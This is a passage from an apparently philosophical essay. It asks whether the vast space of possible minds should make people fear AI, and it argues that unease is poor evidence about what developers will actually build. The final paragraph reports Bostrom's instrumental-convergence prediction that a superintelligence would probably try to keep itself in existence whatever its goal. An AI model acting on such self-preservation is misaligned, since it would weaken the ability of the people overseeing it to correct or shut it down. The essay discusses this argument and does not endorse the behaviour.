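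If the number of possible designs makes it likely that some possible mind is crueller than any human, it makes it equally likely that some possible mind is kinder, wiser or funnier. Sloman thought of the space of possible minds as something to explore, and wanted researchers to learn from squirrels, elephants and spiders. Shanahan says he loves the idea. People who agree about the range of possible minds can therefore react to it in opposite ways.

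People have some reason to be more disturbed than pleased by the range of possible minds. They took comfort in assuming that all minds resemble ours, and a single cruel mind would refute that assumption, however many kind ones exist. They may also care more about avoiding terrible minds than about meeting wonderful ones. But this explains only why they would miss the assumption. Someone who never relied on it, such as a person who grew up expecting the universe to be full of unfamiliar minds, has no such comfort to lose and may simply be curious.

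Unease is also poor evidence about what developers will build, because it depends on the person contemplating the possible minds as well as on the minds themselves. Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky on old science-fiction magazine covers, which sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently thought any creature would notice that she was attractive, when her attractiveness depended on who was looking.

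*Cosmicism and Artificial Intelligence* considers a related objection, that Lovecraftian dread merely projects human fears onto machines. The paper accepts this as a legitimate reading but recommends using the dread to think about minds that really are unlike ours. The dread may be a useful reminder to plan for systems that nobody fully understands, but a forecast would still require evidence about actual systems. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares lack such evidence for their claim that AIs trained by current methods will have preferences very different from human ones.

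Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do, however large the space of possible minds is. If its designers are competent, it will probably pursue the goal they chose. If they made it by copying a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives, though the copying could corrupt them. And because of instrumental convergence, it will probably try to stay in existence whatever its final goal. This third prediction is a reason for fear, but it would apply even if only a handful of minds were possible, because it comes from how agents work.
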